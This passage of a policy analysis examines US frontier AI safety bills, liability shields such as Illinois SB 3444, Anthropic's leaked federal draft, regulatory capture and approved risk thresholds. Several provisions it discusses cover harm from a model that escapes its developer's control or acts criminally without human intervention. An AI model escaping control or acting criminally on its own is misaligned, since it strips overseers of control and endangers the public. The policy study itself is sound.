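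ARI's other main objection is that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, developers wouldn't need to publish a federal framework until January 2028. Even if the first IVO got its license when the rules were due, at the end of June 2027, the largest developers could wait until the end of June 2028 to hire one. States might lose the power to enforce their own laws in the meantime.

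The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers existing state laws. California could argue that its 2025 law imposes no new obligations, but the bill bars states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Supporters want to replace these with a single set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a state-by-state patchwork.

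Carson also warned that careless drafting could displace state laws protecting patients and consumers. The text supports this concern, because the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes or frontier models. A developer might use it to challenge a state law requiring reports when a medical chatbot injures a patient. But none of the three preempted areas clearly includes a direct limit on risk, so a state might still be able to forbid the release of a model above a certain level of danger.

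The bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critical commentary, points out that employees could report an incident to the government confidentially, but the bill would not protect them if their employer fired them for it. The omission matters for the acceptable-level test because employees may be the only people who know that a developer gave its IVO incomplete information.

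### Congress in late 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the Senate bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

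The senators also discussed letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A test of reasonable steps would be closer to negligence law than the House bill's comparison of total benefits and risks, and could require the $100 million safeguard in the earlier example. But if the Secretary accepted a developer's proof, the developer could tell a jury that the government had approved its safeguards.

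In a September 16 letter, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The coalition also asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election.

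In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that may be less willing to displace state laws.

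## Bills that AI developers backed or drafted: Illinois SB 3444 and Anthropic's federal proposal

Developers also try to shape these laws directly. In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from most liability for catastrophes, and Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal safety law in Congress. Legislators had adopted neither by early December, but both show what developers want from such laws.

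### The liability shield in SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. It would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention. The attack on Hugging Face would have been too small to count. A hacking campaign directed by human criminals would not have counted either, whatever its size.

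A developer kept the protection if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it until it released the model.
- It published a report at release that summarized its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

The protocol had to describe the thresholds the developer used, but needed to give only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer might do when a model reached one. No official had to approve the protocol, so the developer would have set its own risk tolerance and earned a defense by meeting it. As under California's law, a vague protocol would have been the safest for the developer to publish.

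A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for the bill's liability protection by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's code of practice, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models. The developer would have kept that protection even if the agency concluded that a model was dangerous. OpenAI had already signed the European code, so it might have qualified with little extra work. The publication duties also did not apply to a new model if the developer foresaw no material difference between that model's risks and those of a model it had already evaluated.

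### How the bill would defeat a negligence claim

Suppose a developer's protocol allows it to release a model once its filters stop 90% of requests for help with chemical weapons. The filters stop 93% in tests, so the developer releases the model. It never looked into a better filter that would have cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a deadly attack by one percentage point. A terrorist then uses the model to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people.

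At $13 million per life, the deaths amount to $1.95 billion. The better filter would have prevented $19.5 million of expected harm a year, nearly ten times its cost, so the families would have a strong negligence case under ordinary law. Under SB 3444 the case would go differently:

1. More than 100 people died because of a chemical weapon, so this is a critical harm.
2. The developer published its documents and followed its own 90% threshold, so it meets the conditions on publication.
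3. The families must show that it was reckless, which usually means that it consciously ignored a serious risk. It overlooked the filter, so they probably can't.
4. The developer wins, and no jury decides whether it should have bought the filter.

If the attack had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, the bill wouldn't have applied and the families could have won. One of Ball's alternatives instead gives the strongest protection for smaller harms. A defender of SB 3444 could argue that lawsuits deter little when the harm far exceeds a company's assets, though this argument fits a trillion-dollar catastrophe better than a $2 billion one. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, and a company of that size could pay for the damage from the attack in this example.

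The bill's provision that a developer "shall not be held liable" would also have covered claims other than negligence, including strict liability. A developer could have argued that it covered lawsuits by the state, as Michigan's drug shield did.

### Two Illinois bills in one spring

OpenAI argued that SB 3444 focused on the most serious risks, kept the technology available to people and businesses, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes OpenAI's support as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed the bill, arguing that a transparency law should keep developers accountable instead of freeing them from liability.

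The bill never reached a committee vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times and then, on May 22, sent the bill back to the committee that assigns legislation.

Days later the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, the bill requiring annual audits from 2028. It was law by July, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The act preserves existing remedies, but victims can't sue under it. Only the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can enforce it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

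OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which Transformer took as a sign that they didn't expect compliance to be onerous. Within a few months, OpenAI had supported both a broad liability shield and a new auditing duty. A developer's support for "AI safety legislation" is therefore weak evidence of how strict the legislation is.

### What Anthropic's draft would do

Anthropic asked for federal rules before drafting its own. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough. The company told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

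Politico published a confidential 37-page draft bill on October 16. The text does not name Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and includes a $500 million revenue test.

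Outside evaluators would assess developers and their models every 180 days. The developer could pay its evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license like the one the FRONTIER Act would require. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

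The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escaped its developer's control. Even then, the department couldn't act alone:

1. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
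2. The department would petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case.
3. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.
4. If the court agreed, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The draft would also require the court to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model on the market. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected to this omission. A judge would surely consider that danger anyway, since the department must prove it, but the developer could prove its lost revenue far more easily than the department could prove the chance of an attack. For a model that earns $40 billion a year, a 45-day suspension would cost about $5 billion in revenue.

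The draft would also stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Up to this point it resembles the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim reports that it is also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a court order suspending a model harder to get than it is now. If the draft had been in force when California sued OpenAI, the state might still have won penalties, but OpenAI could have argued that no state judge could suspend its models.

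Hashim did say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. The draft gives developers no express protection from damages.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the company's policy ideas into the form of a bill for a few congressional offices that had wanted to see them that way. He defended the damage thresholds as the same as California's, and said the draft preserved state common law on liability.

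*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption section, admitting that its wording was "not precise enough". The new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He conceded less on the blocking procedure, which he compared to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

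Mowshowitz answered that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue afterward. Even the workplace safety law allows a court to issue a temporary order without notice to the employer. He also pointed out that the evaluator, whom the developer chooses, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This matters more than the wording of the legal test, because the department can't prove a danger it doesn't know about.

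Amodei gave a fuller account on December 7, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's actions now mattered more than its leaders' statements. According to the Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026), he took responsibility for the draft's broad preemption and for presenting the draft as a complete bill, but said he had never read it because it wasn't a major effort to pass legislation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that Amodei thought his team had gone beyond its task. This account fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on the draft's policies.

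### Amodei's November outline and the charge of capture

By then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had proposed stricter rules: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the plan as a federal minimum that states could exceed, and notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

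David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that he also considered the fear of AI "a panic".

A waiting period's effect on competition answers Sacks's question and also gives his charge some support. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone waits 75 days, its lead shrinks to about a month and a half. If a law makes each company wait 75 days when it reaches the same stage, Anthropic stays four months ahead. A sincere company would therefore want a law instead of a voluntary pause, but so would a company that only wanted to protect its lead. A foreign rival outside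 the law's reach would narrow the gap either way.

Compliance costs could also favor large companies. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the $47 billion annual rate it reported in May, but 10% for a company with $500 million in revenue. 凤凰网 reported that some of Amodei's critics online suspected he wanted strict rules to suppress the open models that compete with Anthropic's.

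Some of these critics support regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't design.

Still, a proposal alone can't show that a company has captured officials, and the White House opposed this one. The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only profit would be unlikely to request. The October draft is better evidence of self-interest, because it would have let Anthropic choose an unlicensed evaluator and made its models hard to suspend. Hashim saw Anthropic's business interests in this weaker draft, whereas Sacks directed his accusation at the stricter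 proposal.

There is some evidence that Anthropic, a single company, has considerable influence over Congress. Punchbowl's sources said that senators from both parties were close to proposing an AI bill in October when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* (2026). Whether this influence served the public depends on whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stronger or weaker.

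### How companies influence American AI policy

In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. The study recorded what experts believed, so it can't establish how often companies succeeded. The outcomes they feared look more like SB 3444 than like the strict rules Sacks objects to.

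Companies have since spent much more on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favor light regulation, and by May 2026 it had spent almost $1 million on one Democratic congressman, Ritchie Torres, Transformer reported. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Companies spend less on direct lobbying. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying, while Meta reported about $26 million.

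In Stigler's account of capture, an industry with a shared interest faces a public that hardly notices. AI companies are spending money against each other, which makes it harder for any one of them to get the rules it wants. But this opposition doesn't protect the public where the companies agree, such as on whether developers should choose their own evaluators.

### Asking for rules, writing them and profiting from them

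Critics often treat a company's request for regulation, its work on a bill's text and its profit from the result as the same thing. The four measures differ on each point:

| Measure | The company's part | What it could gain | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | OpenAI supported it | Protection from most liability for the largest harms | Stalled without a committee vote |
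| SB 315 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Rivals under the same duties, but no liability shield | Law |
| Federal draft | Anthropic wrote it | Evaluators of its choice and limits on the power to block models | Anthropic promised to revise it |
| November outline | Amodei asked for it | Rivals under the same waiting period | No law |

A company has more influence over a bill when it drafts the text than when it only asks for rules. Legislators can accept or reject an argument for rules, but a busy congressional office may start from the company's definitions and never revisit them. A developer would have the same advantage if it proposed the risk figure that an agency then approved. The fact that a company profits from a rule is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a good safety rule can also benefit the safest company.

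California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk, shows how the first two can combine. According to 凤凰网, Amodei said in December that he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he drafted several alternative structures for the bill and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's requests, including one to remove the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before a catastrophe happened. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill.

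Legislators adopted that amendment at a developer's request, and it weakened the bill in developers' favor. They may also have judged a weaker law better than none. The drafters of the European code faced the same choice when companies threatened not to sign.

Amodei added that after California passed SB 53, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A company that only wanted weak rules would have had little reason to do this.

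### The argument against any approval power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the main problem is the government's power to approve models, whoever drafts the law. If an agency could decide when a model was safe enough to release, companies would try to capture the agency and politicians would use it to punish companies they disliked. Cato considers retaliation against AI companies especially likely because people use AI to produce speech.

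Its main evidence comes from events that involved no formal approval law. An executive order had created a voluntary evaluation process for frontier models. When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic couldn't enforce that rule, so it shut the models down for everyone. By Cato's account, Anthropic said that officials had earlier assured it the model was safe, and that they then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no expert report. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

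This experience may explain why Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company protecting itself after a "capricious" administration had targeted it. A court hearing would force officials to present evidence and let the company respond. But Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place, so it might not have prevented the shutdown that Cato describes.

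The episode also weakens the case for having no approval process. Officials kept a model off the market without any formal power to license models, under a standard that nobody outside the government knew. Cato itself concludes that this was in some ways worse than a formal licensing system, which would at least have to follow established procedures and answer to Congress. It wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks, sets clear criteria and limits the regulators' power.

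Those limits would protect developers from officials who wanted to punish them, but would do less about an overly friendly agency, because a developer has no reason to appeal a lenient approval. Someone else would need the right to challenge the approval, such as a state, a competitor or the people the model might harm.

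## The argument that approved risk numbers make developers more accountable

Cato warns about what officials might do with the power to approve AI models, but people who favor approved numbers worry more about the companies that decide now. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies already make unstated judgments about how much a human life is worth, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor, every time they release a model. The paper proposes writing down an acceptable likelihood for each severity of harm, ideally chosen by regulators.

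### Who may accept a risk for other people

Many of the people a catastrophe would kill are not the developer's customers, so they cannot refuse the risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have "more legitimacy and better incentives" than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Developers have made similar statements. In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards. Anthropic says in its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that the best arrangement would probably have third parties judge whether each developer's argument for safety is adequate.

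OpenAI's blueprint gives the government less power than its principle suggests. A federal center would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology markup of the blueprint. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Khan also argues that a government that merely ratified companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process. This is a serious problem for ratification, because the approval of an agency that cannot work out its own figure adds little to the developer's judgment except official standing. The argument from authority better supports a number that the government sets itself.

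Legitimate governments also disagree widely about how much risk to accept. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, British regulators accepted a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators accepted only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. An American agency has no authority to accept a risk for people in India or Brazil, whom an engineered virus would also reach.

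### Proving that a developer broke the limit

Most developers' promises are too vague for outsiders to tell whether they have been broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. Koessler and colleagues argue that choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to excuse whatever risk it finds.

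A binding risk number could also help victims sue for negligence per se, because they could point to the developer's breach instead of persuading a jury what a reasonable developer would have done. They would still have to prove that the breach caused their injuries, as plaintiffs had to after the Three Mile Island accident.

All of this assumes that someone can measure the risk. Suppose the law limits the risk of a mass-casualty attack to 1 in 10,000 per year, and two competent assessors examine the same model:

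| Estimate | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse per year | 5 | 20 |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a successful attempt leads to a mass-casualty attack | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The assessors differ by at most a factor of five on any line, but their results differ by a factor of 100. The first puts the developer's risk at a tenth of the legal limit, and the second puts it at ten times the limit. Waiting won't settle the question, because even if the second assessor is right, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without an attack.

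The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. If both assessors are equally convincing, the developer wins when the regulator or a victim must prove that the developer exceeded the limit, but loses when it must prove that it is within the limit, as a drug company must prove that its drug is safe. A statute that fixed the number but didn't assign the burden of proof would leave the more important choice to the courts.

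After an attack, a jury that had trusted both assessors equally should be about 99% sure that the second was closer to the truth, because the second assessor's estimate of the probability of an attack was 100 times higher. But courts don't usually treat an accident as proof of fault, and the number was supposed to allow enforcement before anyone was hurt.

Developers have trouble even with simpler thresholds, which concern what a model can do rather than how likely a catastrophe is. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

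Koessler and colleagues accept that unreliable estimates are the main weakness of their proposal. For now, they would let a risk number inform decisions without determining them, and would use it mainly to help set testable standards. In the example, a regulator could adopt the second assessor's cautious figures for attempts and consequences, then calculate that safeguards may let through at most 0.5% of attempts. The assessors estimate the actual share at 1% and 5%, so they would agree that the developer had broken the standard even though they still disagreed about the total risk. A victim could then use that breach in court.

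The NRC uses its core damage target this way, and core damage is easier to estimate than deaths. But this approach makes the regulator's assumptions about attackers very important. Koessler and colleagues also expect companies to exploit the uncertainty to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to ask different experts about each step of an attack, so that no single expert controls the total.

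### Developers' changes to their own frameworks

A company can rewrite any limit it wrote itself, and several have done so:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | Would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts test its safeguards, and it notifies law enforcement immediately | "May" give outside experts unredacted documents, and "may" notify law enforcement |
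| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Defined dangerous acceleration of AI research with an example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | Gives no figure, and lets the company consider how little risk it adds to its competitors' |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability | No commitment to pause, and some stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

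Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's change, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents those at xAI and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. But Williams and Freund agree in a more sympathetic analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that Anthropic dropped its pledge.

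Anthropic's main reason for its change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive saw no sense in commitments that bound only the company if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund describe a second reason. Because reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. xAI and Google DeepMind published no comparable explanation of their changes.

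Anthropic's revision was partly a retreat, but the company kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. A footnote in its old pledge had already let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but decided that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

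Competition is a strong argument for a government limit, because a law can hold rivals to the same standard. But the limit has to be the same for every company. If an agency approved each company's own proposal, Anthropic might be held to a strict limit while xAI got a loose one, and competition would still give Anthropic a reason to ask for a looser limit.

The second reason counts against approved numbers. If a voluntary threshold gave Anthropic a reason not to admit reaching it, a binding limit would give every developer a stronger reason not to admit reaching that limit.

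Even with a fixed number, a developer can also loosen its framework in other ways. Anthropic's framework used to have two thresholds for automated AI research. The February version removed the lower one, which a model would reach if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. An approval would have to cover such definitions as well as the number, as Boeing's classification of MCAS showed.

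Governments also loosen their standards, as the NRC's proposal on radiation shows, but they can't do it quietly. An agency that revises a binding rule must generally publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. That procedure would also delay improvements to the rule. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February 24 and July 8, 2026, a pace no agency could match, and that speed is useful when a company learns that a safeguard doesn't work.

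### Publishing the trade-off

People can calculate total risk from published numbers, but not from a word like "acceptable". If five developers each had approval for a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000 per year, or 1 in 200 over a decade. Voters could then ask whether the benefits were worth that risk, and whether a sixth developer should get the same allowance.

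Publication could also help in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers' secrecy about their testing and safeguards makes it hard to establish who is liable when harm occurs.

However, the number means little without the assumptions behind it, and some of those have to stay secret, such as a government's intelligence on terrorist groups or the weak points of a developer's filters. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact their reports to protect security and trade secrets, categories that Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator. Officials could then check the estimate, but the public would still have to trust them.

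A legislature could also order developers to publish a risk estimate without the government approving it, and leave the public to judge it. Approval might even discourage people from challenging the figure if they took it as settled. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) favors mandatory vetting but cautions that a finding of safety is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

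### Preserving lawsuits and raising the standard

The simplest way to keep an approved level a minimum standard is to preserve lawsuits, as the three state AI laws do. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, would go further by ruling out any immunity, safe harbor or presumption for a developer that passes a government examination. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, provides that compliance with regulations "does not by itself defeat liability". A jury could still consider compliance, and the provision covers only claims under the act.

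Clauses meant to protect lawsuits can fail, as *Durnell* and *Geier* showed. They are more likely to work in a law that also lets developers exceed their approved safeguards without permission. A state clause can't protect lawsuits from a federal statute that overrides it.

The drawback is that developers get less in return for stating a number that a jury might hold against them. TechNet made a similar complaint about California's voluntary program. The complaint has less force if approval is compulsory, since developers then need no reward for taking part. OpenAI backed the Illinois liability shield, but only months later its blueprint accepted liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbor. Khan notes that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves the details to others.

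Approvals could also expire, requiring developers to justify their risk again with current evidence, or the limit could tighten on fixed dates. Tightening a limit works badly when nobody can measure the risk. If the limit in the example fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the first assessor would still pass the developer and the second would still fail it. A falling limit on the share of attempts that get past the safeguards would have more effect. But legislators would have to set the dates before they knew what was achievable, and they might relax the requirement when a deadline arrived, as Congress did with the 737 MAX's cockpit alerts.

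ARI would instead have a regulator revise the minimum standards on a fixed cycle, using outside research and the findings of government examiners who test models and inspect developers' practices. Technical requirements could change, but the margin of safety could never fall below the previous cycle's. If one developer demonstrated a better safeguard, the regulator could require all developers to adopt it.

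This addresses the ceiling effect directly, but it could make developers reluctant to reveal how far they can reduce risk. A company that cut its filters' failure rate from 1% to 0.1% might have to meet 0.1% forever, even if a later model made that far more expensive. It might still disclose the improvement if its rivals would find the new standard harder to meet.

The system would also need many expert examiners. Sexton puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million. Sexton also warns that agencies can take years to act and shares Cato's concern about political control over releases. ARI would limit emergency orders to 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

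ARI's plan would let states set stricter rules, which conflicts with the single national framework that OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This expiry date gives Congress a reason to review the law, but if Congress failed to act, the minimum standards would disappear too.

### Strict liability alongside approval

A legislature could also make approval nearly irrelevant to lawsuits over catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill for states, would impose strict liability on frontier developers when their models cause any of the following:

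- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries could come from one event or add up over 12 months. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed would have removed most liability at a similar level of harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company, and that strict liability gives developers a reason to make models safe before release. A regulator could still set a risk limit, because the bill doesn't change agencies' powers, and developers that could pay for the harm would still have a financial reason to reduce risk below that limit.

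The bill does least about the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them and mandatory insurance would cover only part of what the company couldn't pay. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill has no exception for misuse, so Ball's objection to making developers pay for their customers' crimes applies to it.

Developers that release a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from any version of the model, even though they can't recall it. That could discourage open releases. Mistral, a French developer of open models, defended such releases to Axios as a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

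### The British duty to go below the limit

British safety law combines a maximum risk with a duty to reduce risk further. The approach comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, as Koessler and colleagues explain. For nuclear plants, regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It may refuse a further precaution only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

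Suppose a similar rule applied to an AI developer whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. If the safeguard cost $80 million a year, an ordinary cost-benefit test would let the developer skip it. Under the British test, the developer would probably have to adopt it, because the cost is only 1.6 times the benefit. The developer could refuse if the safeguard cost $2 billion.

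The duty is also stricter than negligence because, when British authorities prosecute a company under the act, the company must prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the best information. Victims can't sue for a breach of the act's general duties, but they can still sue for negligence.

Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call the British duty vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The NRC makes a similar complaint about ALARA, the American counterpart for radiation. The British test would let a developer stop reducing risk once the cost of doing more was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but the act doesn't say what ratio meets that standard, so a developer couldn't be certain in advance that it had done enough.

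Uncertain estimates weaken this duty less than they weaken a limit alone. If the second of the two assessors is right, the developer is over the limit and must reduce its risk whatever the cost. If the first is right, and the catastrophe they have in mind would cost $1 trillion, halving the risk prevents only $5 million of expected harm a year, so the developer could probably refuse the $80 million safeguard. But if a safeguard with the same effect cost $3 million, the developer would have to adopt it under either estimate, and a regulator could enforce that without first proving which assessor was correct.
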